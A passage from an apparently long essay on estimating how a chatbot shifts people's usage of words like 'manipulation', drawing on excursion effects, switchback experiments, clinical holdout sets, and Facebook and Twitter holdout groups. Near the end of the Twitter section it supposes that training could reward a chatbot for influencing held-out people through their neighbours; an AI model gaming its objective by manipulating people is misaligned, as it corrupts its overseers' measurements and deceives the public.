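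β(t) = E[ Y_(t+1)(Ā_(t−1), 1) − Y_(t+1)(Ā_(t−1), 0) ]

Both terms have the same history, produced by the trial's random draws. The person follows the trial's normal schedule until t, then makes an "excursion" from it, in which the probability of getting a suggestion is set to either 1 or 0. The expectation averages over all the histories the schedule can produce, weighted by their probability.

Researchers average over histories because there are far too many to study separately. Before the last decision point, a person could have had any of 2^209 histories (more than 10^62), but 37 people can have at most 37 of them. Qian (2025) notes in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* that older methods, which model fixed sequences of treatments, would need more parameters than such a trial can reliably estimate, unless researchers make strong assumptions about behavior.

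The average also indicates to developers whether an app should send a message more or less often than it did in the trial, as Lin and Qian (2026) explain in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*. They add that the average doesn't compare always sending the message with never sending it.

An excursion effect therefore depends on the treatment schedule. Qian and colleagues compare an app that sends a suggestion every other day with one that sends four a day. People who get four a day may be so tired of them that another has no effect, while the same suggestion might still work on the lighter schedule. In *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016), Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual, since causal effects normally don't depend on how often an experiment happened to give the treatment. They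 recommend that researchers always report the distribution of treatments along with the effect.

### An erased answer is an excursion

The counterfactual oracle's erasures fit this definition if A_t is 1 when people read the answer and 0 when an erasure hides it. The quantity the oracle is rewarded for predicting, E(F | E), is then the average of Y_(t+1)(Ā_(t−1), 0), the second term of the excursion effect. HeartSteps withheld 40 percent of its suggestions, but an oracle might withhold 1 percent of its answers, so this average would describe usage after one erasure when people have read nearly all the earlier answers.

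A small invented model shows how far this can be from uninfluenced usage. Suppose a chatbot publishes one answer a day that the whole town reads, and its answers treat clicking past a privacy notice as "consent". Let u_t be the share of people on day t who would call this consent:

u_t = 0.9 u_(t−1) + 0.1(0.30) + 0.02 A_t

Each day, usage moves a tenth of the way back toward 0.30, and an answer that people read raises it by 0.02. If nobody reads an answer, usage settles at its uninfluenced level of 0.30. If people read one every day, it settles at 0.50, where the daily decrease of 0.1 × 0.20 cancels the daily increase of 0.02.

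When an erasure hides one answer, usage that day is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.48, as a perfectly accurate oracle would predict. The excursion effect is 0.02, only a tenth of the chatbot's total influence of 0.20.

Usage after k hidden answers in a row is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.9^k. The table compares this with the probability that k independent draws all hide the answer.

| Hidden answers in a row | Usage | Probability at 1% erasure | Probability at 40% erasure |
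|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 1 in 100 | 2 in 5 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 98 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 22 | 0.32 | 1 in 10^44 | 1 in 570 million |

It takes 22 hidden answers in a row to bring usage within 0.02 of the uninfluenced level. If the company gives one answer a day and erases 1 percent of them, it would wait about 10^44 days for such a run, far longer than the age of the universe. In this model, unlimited data would identify the baseline, but no company could collect enough data to find it this way.

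The average reading on erased days also depends on how often the company erases answers. If it erases them with probability p, the average is 0.30 + 0.18(1 − p), because with more frequent erasures people have seen fewer answers on earlier days. The average is about 0.48 when 1 percent of answers are erased and 0.41 when 40 percent are. Two companies that erase at different rates could therefore study the same town with the same chatbot, survey it perfectly, and still report different usage when an answer is hidden.

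### Adding up single silences

Boruvka and colleagues also define *lagged effects*, which measure how a treatment today changes outcomes several occasions later. The company could use these to recover the baseline from isolated erasures, without observing a long silence. Hiding one answer about consent lowers usage by 0.02 on the same day, 0.018 on the next, 0.0162 on the day after that, and so on. These reductions add up to 0.20, and subtracting them from 0.50 gives the baseline of 0.30.

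This works only if the effects of separate answers add up. Suppose instead that usage is 0.50 whenever people have read at least one answer in the last 22 days, and 0.30 otherwise. Erasing a single answer changes nothing on any day, because the other answers keep usage at 0.50. The company would add up effects that are all zero and conclude that uninfluenced usage is 0.50 rather than 0.30. It would discover the mistake only if it erased 22 answers in a row.

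When several answers repeat the same lesson, the effect of each could easily depend on the others. In HeartSteps, too, the effect of a suggestion seems to have depended on how many had come before it, although other things also changed during the six-week trial.

Researchers can also study longer excursions. In *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes*, Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2020) show how to estimate what happens if the app sends a message now, followed by nothing at the next m decision points. They give more weight to observed sequences that were less likely under the trial's schedule. But Qian warns that these weights can become unstable when the sequence of interest is very different from what the trial normally did. At 1 percent erasure, a run of 22 silences, if the data contained one, would get a weight of 10^44.

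### Switching off for a month at a time

The company can make long silences common by randomizing 30-day blocks instead of single answers. It makes one random draw for each block and hides either all of the block's answers or none. If it hides one block in a hundred, it still hides only 1 percent of its answers, but the hidden answers now come in 30-day runs.

This is a *switchback experiment*, in which researchers repeatedly turn something on and off for a whole system. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to studies of dairy cows in the 1930s and 1940s, which alternated each cow's diet to see how it affected her milk. Comparing each cow with herself helps because cows differ greatly in how much milk they give.

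Online platforms use switchbacks for a different reason, to limit interference between participants. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behavior affects the drivers who still have the old ones, so the company switches the whole city at once. Likewise, if the chatbot stops answering everyone in a town, nobody there can pick up new usage from a neighbor who read its answer that morning. Neighbors can still pass on what they read last month, so carryover remains a problem.

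Researchers deal with carryover by discarding the observations from a *washout* or *burn-in* period just after each switch. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, the effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing platform typically disappears after an hour or two, so the company can discard two hours and still have most of the day's data.

In the consent example, a silent month that follows a long run of answers starts with usage close to 0.50. If the company averages all 30 days, it gets 0.36. If it discards the first 21 days and averages the other nine, it gets 0.31, which is close to the true 0.30.

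Hu and Wager calculate how carryover affects the error of an experiment when the influence of each action fades exponentially, as it does here. Making the experiment a thousand times longer reduces the error to about a thirtieth if there is no carryover, but only to about a tenth if there is carryover and a standard analysis keeps every observation. Discarding the burn-in period at the start of each block nearly restores the rate achieved without carryover, provided that the treatment effect is similar in the discarded and remaining periods. For cases where the effects differ, Hu and Wager propose a correction. Random draws often give two neighboring blocks the same setting, and because nothing switches between them, researchers can keep the early observations of the second block and give them extra weight.

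The remaining drawback is that long blocks leave few random draws. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a ride-hailing experiment with 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000, which gives only 20 independent assignments. A chatbot company with 30-day blocks would have 12 a year. If it hid answers in one block out of a hundred, it would wait about eight years on average for its first month without answers, and a news story about a data leak could spoil that month's survey. If it hid answers in half the blocks, it would have about six such months a year, but the town would lose half its answers.

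Users would also notice, and those who expect the chatbot to return in March may save their questions for then or copy its old answers before it stops answering. Liu and Zhong call this *anticipation* and give the example of a rider who turns down a fare because the company has announced a lower one for later. Erasing a single answer avoids this problem because nobody knows in advance which answer it will be.

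### When influence does not fade

A washout has to last longer than the chatbot's influence, so the company needs to know how long the influence lasts. Liu and Zhong offer a test in which researchers check whether treatments more than a short time ago still affect outcomes. If they detect an effect, they repeat the test with longer and longer gaps until they no longer do. This gives only a lower bound on the influence's duration. The company might learn that the influence lasts more than three weeks, but failing to detect it after four weeks doesn't prove that it has gone.

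Hu and Wager assume that the influence of the system's past gradually fades, which they say rules out cases where the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. A usage that has entered a training manual is one such lasting effect, because people keep learning it from the manual during every silent month.

Suppose that 0.12 of the chatbot's total influence of 0.20 has become permanent in this way. During a silent month, usage falls from 0.50 and levels off at about 0.42, which still includes the permanent 0.12. The washout seems to have worked because usage has stopped changing, and a longer one would give the same result.

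Another town could produce identical data if its uninfluenced usage were 0.42 and the chatbot's influence faded completely. The switchback would correctly measure an on–off difference of 0.08 in both towns, but the baseline would be 0.30 in one and 0.42 in the other. The company therefore couldn't identify the baseline from these data, even with an unlimited number of silent months. If none of the influence faded, usage would stay at 0.50 whether the chatbot was on or off, and the company might conclude that it had never influenced anyone. An experiment on X's feed, described later, found signs of influence that outlasts its source.

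HeartSteps offers a weak hint of the same problem. Qian estimated how suggestions in the first five weeks affected participants' average daily steps in week 6. The first suggestion seemed to add 344 steps a day, and the estimate fell by 3.4 for each later decision point, so suggestions sent weeks earlier seemed to matter more than recent ones. The confidence intervals are wide and include zero, and the one for the first suggestion runs from −74 to 761. If early suggestions do have the most lasting effects, erasing later ones would leave much of the influence in place. The app was also still sending suggestions in week 6, and Qian notes that the results might have been different if it had stopped.

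Health researchers randomize the same person repeatedly only for some questions. BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, texted users a step goal each morning, and its developers wanted to know whether an occasional day without a goal would lead people to walk more over the four months. Qian and colleagues explain that, to test this, the developers randomized each person once, at the start, and kept them on the same plan throughout. In the same trial, the app made a random draw five times a day to decide whether to send an activity suggestion, because the developers also wanted to know what effect a single suggestion had over the next half hour.

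## Medical risk scores: patients held out so that a model can be retrained

Health services lose their baseline in a similar way when they update a *risk score*, a model that estimates each patient's chance of an illness. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) study a score called ASPRE. It uses measurements from early ultrasound scans to estimate a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and endangers mother and fetus. Aspirin reduces that risk by more than a third, but it has slight risks too, so doctors prescribe it only to women who seem likely enough to need it.

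Populations change, so statisticians have to refit the score every few years. Recent medical records include women who took aspirin because their score was high and stayed healthy because they took it. A score refitted to these records underestimates the risk for similar women.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example. Without a score, 60 percent of women with certain measurements would develop pre-eclampsia. With the score, nearly all of them take aspirin and only 2 percent become ill. The refitted score therefore puts the risk for women with those measurements at about 2 percent, which reassures their doctors, and 70 percent of the next group become ill. This is worse than having no score, because without one some doctors would have prescribed aspirin on their own judgment.

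### Risk with and without the score

Let f_t(x) be the probability that a patient with measurements x becomes ill at time t if no score is in use. Let g_t(x; ρ) be the same probability when doctors use a score ρ. In the example, f is 60 percent and g is 2 percent. Doctors need to know f, the patient's risk before they respond to the score. *Naive updating* fits the new score to patients whose doctors already used the old one, so it estimates g instead of f, no matter how many records it uses.

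Repeatedly updating the model doesn't recover f either. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) finds that, under some conditions, repeated naive updating converges to a score that correctly predicts the risk remaining after doctors have acted on that score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, and whose chance of treatment is proportional to the score. A "stable" score might then be 30 percent.

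For example, suppose doctors treat half of such patients when the score is 30 percent and five in six when it is 50 percent. The first score, fitted before anyone used it, is 50 percent, so doctors treat five in six patients and the risk falls to about 17 percent. The next score is therefore 17 percent, so doctors treat fewer patients and the risk rises to 39 percent. Later scores are 24 percent, then 34 percent, and eventually 30 percent. Doctors then treat half the patients, and the average of the 50 percent risk without treatment and the 10 percent risk with it is 30 percent. The score is now accurate, but half the patients go untreated, however cheap the treatment is. Like the self-confirming prediction of 10.5 for company 20, the score is correct only because people react to it.

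Statisticians can't work out f from the records, even if they know exactly which score doctors used. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that different versions of f are compatible with the same g, even when they assume that a more accurate score prevents more illness. The chatbot's logs have the same limitation.

A company that retrained its chatbot every year on what users currently call manipulation would also be updating naively, and its errors might be harder to notice than a doctor's. When a risk score is too low, more patients become ill, and the next refit raises it. But if a chatbot uses the word "manipulation" too narrowly, its users start to do the same, and the next survey seems to confirm the chatbot's usage.

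### Holding patients out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that the health service choose some patients at random and not calculate a score for them. Their doctors follow the best practice available without a score, which may still include aspirin. Statisticians fit the new score to these patients alone, and doctors use it for everyone else until the next update. The holdout period comes shortly before each update, so that the data are recent.

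Patients whose doctors decided against aspirin can't replace the holdout group, even though learning from them would let everyone have a score. Ordinary care, under which f is the risk, includes giving some patients aspirin, so untreated patients alone don't represent it. They are also a selected group, because their doctors had seen a score and may have noticed signs of good health that never entered the records.

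Recording every prescription doesn't fully solve this. If doctors always treat patients above a certain score, the records contain no untreated patients above it. If doctors treat only some of them, the reasons may be missing from the records. Assigning aspirin at random would remove that problem, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this worse than a holdout because it takes the treatment decision away from patients' doctors. Patients whose doctors happen not to use the score could serve as a natural holdout group if both the patients and the doctors are typical.

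### How many patients to hold out

A small holdout group produces an inaccurate score for everyone else, while a large one leaves many patients without a score. If N patients arrive between updates and n of them are held out, the total expected cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the cost per held-out patient, such as the chance of pre-eclampsia, and k₂(n) is the cost per patient when doctors use a score fitted to n people. If we count only the cost above what a perfect score would achieve, and if k₂(n) = c/n for some constant c, the best size is n = √(cN/k₁). A population four times as large then needs a holdout group only twice as large.

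This assumes a fixed time between updates. If statisticians can also update more often as the population grows, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total excess cost grows only as N^(2/3), where N is now the number of patients per year. A thousand times as many patients would then mean only a hundred times as much excess illness. The proof assumes that

- the true risk changes gradually,
- the squared error of a score fitted to n patients shrinks in proportion to 1/n,
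- excess illness is proportional to that squared error, and
- patients arrive at a steady average rate.

The exponent comes from balancing three sources of loss. Suppose there are about N^(1/3) updates a year, each with a holdout group of about N^(1/3) patients. About N^(2/3) people are then held out each year. The other patients, nearly N of them, have scores with a squared error of about 1/N^(1/3), so their total loss is also about N^(2/3). The time between updates is 1/N^(1/3) of a year, so the loss from changes in the true risk since the last update is at most of the same order. Ignoring constants, a million patients a year would mean 100 updates with 100 people held out for each.

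Few health services could update a score twice a week. With a fixed interval, the excess cost grows in proportion to N, because the score becomes outdated for everyone between updates. For large populations, the excess cost is still almost as low as it would be if statisticians could observe f without withholding the score from anyone. Naive updating and never updating do worse, and their excess cost grows at least in proportion to N even when the interval is short.

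For pre-eclampsia, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a population of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year. The risk score is updated every five years, so each update covers 400,000 pregnancies. They estimate that the best holdout size is 12,684, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, gives 13,313. They recommend holding out about 12,000, or 3 percent of the pregnancies. They didn't have the original patient data, so they estimated the improvement in accuracy from synthetic data.

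Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that a held-out woman's risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354 percent, compared with 2.034 percent for a woman whose doctor has the score. Holding out 12,684 women would therefore lead to about 41 extra cases in five years. The whole population would have about 8,200 cases, compared with about 9,400 if nobody had a score. The total changes little if the holdout group is slightly larger or smaller than the best size. They advise choosing a group that is too large rather than too small, because the total can rise faster below the best size than above it.

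### The ethical objection

The 41 women become ill because their doctors didn't have a score that the health service could have calculated. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of the researchers behind the holdout method, explains why the usual defense of randomized trials doesn't apply. A trial is normally acceptable because doctors are uncertain which treatment is better. But the people running a holdout withhold the score even though they believe it helps, and a patient who doesn't know about the holdout may reasonably expect to have a score.

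Asking for consent would help individual patients, but volunteers differ from other people, so a score fitted to them would be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also consider holding out whole hospitals or regions at random. Patients in the same place would then receive the same care, but the standard of care would depend on where people live.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anyone out also harms patients, because errors in the score then affect the whole population, while a holdout confines most of the harm to a few people. This argument depends on how much a missing score matters. Chislett and colleagues find a holdout easier to justify for a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year, since doctors have time to notice problems in other ways. For a system that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15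 minutes, they call a holdout a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

The objection is weaker for a chatbot, because few people would be harmed if it declined to discuss whether flattery is manipulation. Chislett and colleagues note that holdouts may be trivial to introduce where predictions don't affect anyone's well-being, as when a social media platform predicts which advertisements people will click.

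### What health services do instead

In 2024, Chislett and colleagues described holdout groups for updating risk scores as "not yet standard". They cite a Welsh trial that randomized the introduction of a score for emergency admissions, but the trial was designed to measure the score's effects, not to retrain it.

Scotland updated its own score without a holdout group. Public Health Scotland calculates the score, called SPARRA, every month for almost the entire population, and family doctors can see it. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built the fourth version using records from about 4.8 million people. Doctors were already using the third version during the years these records cover, so the team proposed showing them whichever of the two scores was higher. This guards against underestimates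 and only slightly reduces accuracy, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it untenable in the long term because the overestimates accumulate if each update takes the highest of all previous scores.

The chatbot company could do something similar by having its chatbot avoid anything people called manipulation either before the launch or now. If the chatbot led people to use the word more narrowly, that wouldn't permit it to do anything more. But this rule wouldn't measure how people would use the word without the chatbot's influence, and if the company repeated it at every update, the list of forbidden acts could only grow.

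More recent work looks for ways to avoid withholding scores. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) compare random withholding to a perpetual or recurring randomized trial, which becomes harder to defend once a score is part of standard care. They propose estimating the treatment's effect separately and using it to calculate how many patients would have become ill without the model. In their simulations, a model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. The apparent share of correct alerts then had a relative error of about 65 percent, although the model was as accurate as before. Their correction closely recovered the true values.

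The correction assumes that researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets treated and who becomes ill, and no data can test this. For language usage, the "treatment" would be every conversation in which someone picked up the chatbot's way of speaking, including conversations between people who have never used it, and these are harder to count than prescriptions.

### From patients to speakers

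The holdout method assumes that a score doesn't affect patients who don't have one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think this is generally reasonable in medicine. It is true of the illness itself, since one woman's pre-eclampsia doesn't cause another's, but it may fail when the same doctor treats patients with and without scores. A doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may learn which measurements lead to high ones and apply that knowledge to a held-out patient.

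Doctors can also lose skills. The ASCO Post reports on a study at four Polish colonoscopy centers that introduced an AI system to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the centers did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without, and the rate without it was 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. With the AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, according to Healthcare in Europe.

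In the later period, detection was about three points higher with AI than without it, but even with AI it was about three points lower than before the AI was introduced. The later colonoscopies without AI were a poor baseline for judging its effect because the doctors doing them had become used to working with it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study is observational, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the fall. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, suggests that the same problem may have affected the control groups in earlier randomized trials.

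Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues aren't very worried about doctors who learn from a score. They count any lasting change in doctors' habits as part of the ordinary drift that makes updates necessary. This makes sense for their purpose, because the same doctors will use the next score, so it should estimate the risk under the care they would now give without it. But a designer who wants to measure usage free of AI influence can't count lasting changes as drift, because they include the influence the designer is trying to remove.

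If the changes don't last, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only held-out patients and others only patients with scores. Speakers are harder to separate than doctors, because held-out people keep talking with the chatbot's users. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, distinguish predictions that affect only a sample, such as an app's existing users, from predictions that affect the whole population, and prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A holdout group can remove only effects limited to the sample from the data.

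A health service can also start its holdout later than a chatbot company can. New pregnancies keep arriving, and doctors generally make the aspirin decision once for each, so the service can wait until shortly before an update to hold patients out. A chatbot company has to hold people out from its first day to avoid carryover from earlier use, so each person gives up much more than one score.

Finding enough people is easier. To estimate a share p to within a margin d with 95 percent confidence, a simple random sample needs about

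n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

people. For a share near 30 percent and a margin of one percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0001, or about 8,100 people. For a share near 50 percent, it is about 9,600. The number barely depends on the size of the population when the population is large, so a company with 100 million users could hold out fewer than one in 10,000 of them and ask each person about many words and acts.

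If a whole country had the same shares as the invented town, a survey of 9,600 held-out people would typically give an interval of about 49 to 51 percent. A survey of a million would give about 49.9 to 50.1 percent, still ten points below uninfluenced usage.

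## Facebook and Twitter: users exempted from the start

Facebook and Twitter have both run holdouts for years, as the chatbot company would need to do to avoid carryover. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the feeds of a small random group of users. When Twitter began ranking feeds in 2016, it left a random group's feeds unranked. Each group contains millions of accounts, so chance hardly affects the results, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the study design.

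### Facebook's users without ads

When someone joins Facebook, the company runs their user ID through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but never changes. That number determines whether the person sees ads in their newsfeed. About 0.5 percent of users see none for as long as they keep the account. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts this group at roughly 14.5 million people.

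Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how much ads bother people. Its members don't know they are in it, according to slides by Collis and colleagues, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their answers to suit the experiment. Facebook keeps the group to check that its systems work as expected and to notice if too many ads change how people use the site. A short experiment could miss such changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the music-streaming service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to audio ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

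Over two weeks in spring 2022, the researchers offered Facebook users in 13 countries money to stop using the site for a month. Each person could accept or refuse two offers, one after the other. The first was chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, and the main results use only the answers to that one. Some of the offers were real. Facebook emailed 381 respondents and paid the 113 who accepted and stayed away for the whole month.

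One answer per person doesn't reveal anyone's exact price, but the pattern of refusals reveals the median. The researchers modeled the probability that someone without ads refuses an offer of x dollars as

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ ln x)))

where the data determine β₀ and β₁. Half of the users refuse when β₀ + β₁ ln x = 0, so the median price is exp(−β₀/β₁). They estimated the median for users with ads in the same way.

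Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a median price of $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, based on 53,083 respondents, about a quarter of whom were in the no-ads group. The difference is not statistically significant. The study had a better than 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of more than $3.18, so ads probably don't change the median user's valuation by more than about a tenth.

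Ads did reduce the time people spent on Facebook, by 9.4 percent compared with users without ads. The results from a holdout group can therefore depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure.

Survey respondents from the two groups may differ from each other more than the full groups do. Among people who saw the invitation, 3.1 percent of the no-ads group and 2.4 percent of the ads group completed the survey, a statistically significant difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the responses so that the sample matched all users in age, gender, number of friends and several other characteristics. The results were similar with and without the weights, but weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

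Low response rates could undo much of the benefit of a lottery. Suppose 3 percent of a holdout group answer a survey about flattery, and half of them call it manipulation. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the share of the whole group who would call it manipulation could be anywhere from 1.5 to 98.5 percent. The company would do better to survey a few thousand held-out people and work hard to reach all of them than to send millions of invitations that most people ignore.

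Four of the study's seven authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook, and have a financial interest in the company. A fifth worked there during the research, and the other two have received unrestricted gifts from it. The researchers registered their plan for the 2022 survey in advance but departed from it by leaving out each person's answer to the second offer, because the first offer seemed to have influenced that answer. They report no difference between the groups whether or not these answers are included.

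The exemption from ads isn't quite complete either. Members of the no-ads group may still see ads outside the newsfeed, such as banners on the desktop site, although these are a very small fraction of Facebook's ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that nobody in the group has ever seen an ad in the newsfeed. But the median respondent's account was more than 11 years old in 2022, so most respondents joined before the experiment began in 2013. If Facebook showed any of them ads before then, some effects of those ads could have carried over.

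### Exempting one user or everyone

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their result applies to one user who stops receiving ads while everyone else still gets them, not to a Facebook without ads. Economists call this a *partial equilibrium* estimate because it leaves out how the rest of the economy would respond. If Facebook removed ads for everyone, the products on sale, their prices and the posts on the site could all change. The researchers cite evidence that when digital advertising became less effective in the United States, markets became more concentrated and prices rose.

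Removing ads for everyone would also change Facebook's finances. In early 2022, its average revenue was $3.18 per user per month worldwide and about $16 in the United States and Canada. Other people's ads therefore pay for the service the no-ads group uses. Without ad revenue, Facebook might have to charge a fee or offer less, and the survey can't measure how much people would value that version because none of them has used it.

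In the notation for the invented town, the no-ads group shows the average of Y_i(z) when z_i = 0 and nearly every other entry in the list is 1. Person i's outcome in a world without ads would be Y_i(**0**). Comparing the no-ads group with everyone else identifies the average effect of a person's own exposure when almost everyone else is exposed, provided that people stay in their groups and the surveys reach them. Anything ads change equally for both groups, such as prices, cancels out.

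The same holds for the town's holdout group, whose members are surrounded by users of the chatbot. Holding out a smaller share of people increases their exposure. When a company exempts 0.5 percent of users, an exempt user with 200 friends has on average one friend who is also exempt. If spillover in the town grows in proportion to the share of people who use the chatbot, holding out 0.5 percent of the town instead of 10 percent would lower the holdout average from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Holding out half the town would raise it to about 54 percent, still below the uninfluenced usage of 60 percent.

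If the company knew spillover was proportional, it could calculate the 60 percent from the averages at two levels of coverage. A single permanent holdout group provides only one level, so the company would have to vary coverage across whole communities.

### Twitter's unranked feeds

Twitter originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced machine learning models that select and order posts according to how likely each user is to like, share or answer them. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues report in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2021) that the company randomly excluded 1 percent of accounts from this ranking. The comparison group was a random 4 percent of accounts with the normal ranked feed.

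Twitter assigned existing accounts to a ranked or unranked group when the experiment began and new accounts when people created them, and each account kept its assignment permanently. By June 2020 the unranked group contained 11.6 million accounts. Many belonged to bots or to people who no longer used them, but nearly 2 million were active on a given day. People in the ranked group could temporarily switch to seeing the newest posts first, and the study still counted those who did as part of that group. Removing them would have left a group selected for being content with ranking.

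Huszár and colleagues measured how much ranking increased the audience for a set of posts. They counted a person as having seen a post if at least half of it was visible on the screen for half a second. For a set of posts T on a given day, let R₁ be the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of them, and R₀ the number in the unranked group. The *amplification* of T is

a(T) = ((R₁ + 1) / (4R₀ + 1) − 1) × 100%

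The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large, and adding 1 prevents division by zero. If 1,000 people in the unranked group and 6,000 in the ranked group see a party's posts, an account with a ranked feed is 1.5 times as likely to see them, so the amplification is about 50 percent.

The study covered posts made between April and August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. Ranking increased the audience of every party in the main comparison, in some cases to more than three times its unranked size. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. The difference was greatest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent, and in the United Kingdom, where it amplified the Conservatives by 176 percent and Labour by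 112 percent. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

For individual politicians, however, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's politicians may share an audience. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people in the group with unranked feeds, with no overlap, and 200 people in an equally large group with ranked feeds. Each politician's amplification is 100 percent. If ranking shows both politicians to the same 200 people, the party reaches 200 people in both groups and its amplification is zero. If ranking shows them to different people, the party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100 percent. Even with millions of randomly assigned accounts, the result can therefore depend on whether amplification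 is measured for individual politicians or for whole parties.

The results for news also depended on which of two organizations' ratings the researchers used to judge how far American outlets lean left or right. With one set of ratings, ranking amplified strongly partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and those on the right slightly more than those on the left. With the other, the main difference was that the most left-leaning outlets gained less than the rest. The results of a usage survey would likewise depend on which acts its designers chose to ask about.

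The Twitter study also had ties to the company, since five of its six authors were current or former employees and the sixth was a paid consultant. Later work from outside the company supports the main result. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined users' feeds after Twitter changed owners but before it became X, and again found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in ranked feeds than in unranked ones.

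Neither result shows why this happens, because ranking models learn from what users already like. When Twitter published the study, it acknowledged that explaining the pattern is much harder than detecting it. A chatbot company that found a gap between users and non-users would have similar trouble explaining it, since the gap could come from the chatbot's phrasing or from its tendency to agree with what each user already thought.

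### When the control group reads everyone else's posts

People with unranked feeds still follow people with ranked ones. If ranking shows a politician's post to more people, more of them may share it, and those shares also appear in unranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues conclude that the control group "can never be isolated from indirect effects of personalization" and that the experiment therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of ranking's average effect. They expect these indirect effects to make the two groups more alike, so the study probably understates the influence of ranking.

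For example, suppose a party would reach 100 in every 1,000 people if nobody had a ranked feed. With ranking, it reaches 250 in every 1,000 people who have ranked feeds, and their sharing raises its reach among people with unranked feeds to 125 in every 1,000. The study would report an amplification of 100 percent, although ranking increased the party's reach among people with ranked feeds by 150 percent.

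The researchers offer this expectation as an intuition. It is plausible for the reach of posts but may not always hold for words. A held-out person irritated by colleagues who excuse flattery as tact might start calling more of it manipulation. The holdout group's average rate of calling flattery manipulation could then be higher than it would be without the chatbot's influence, and the gap between users and non-users would overstate that influence. A single holdout group isn't enough to determine which way the spillover goes.

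Ranking may also affect what people write. A politician who learns that angry posts do well in ranked feeds may write more of them, and followers with unranked feeds will see those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that, compared with a newest-first feed, Twitter's engagement-based ranking favored posts that expressed anger or hostility toward political opponents. An unranked feed restores the order of posts but not what people would have written if ranking had never existed.

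Other algorithms still personalized the unranked group's search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, according to Huszár and colleagues. A suggestion can have a lasting effect, because posts from every account a person adds will appear in their unranked feed. The study therefore measures the effect of ranking only one part of the site, although users spend the most active time there.

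Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the experiment was part of the reason the ranked feed changed between 2016 and 2020. Twitter didn't train its ranking models on data from the unranked group, but it routinely tested their predictions on that group before deciding whether to introduce new features. The holdout group and the system would be more closely connected if a company used the group to define "manipulation" for its chatbot, because the chatbot's goal would then depend on what held-out people said. Training that rewarded compliance could also reward the chatbot for influencing those people through their neighbors.

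Ending a user's exposure doesn't necessarily reset a recommendation system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that temporarily promoted videos of celebrities telling users to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers argue that the system had learned that these users liked celebrity videos and kept showing them related ones. An experiment that changes existing users' feeds, as one did on X in 2023, therefore begins after the users and the system have adapted to each other.

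### What can go wrong over the years

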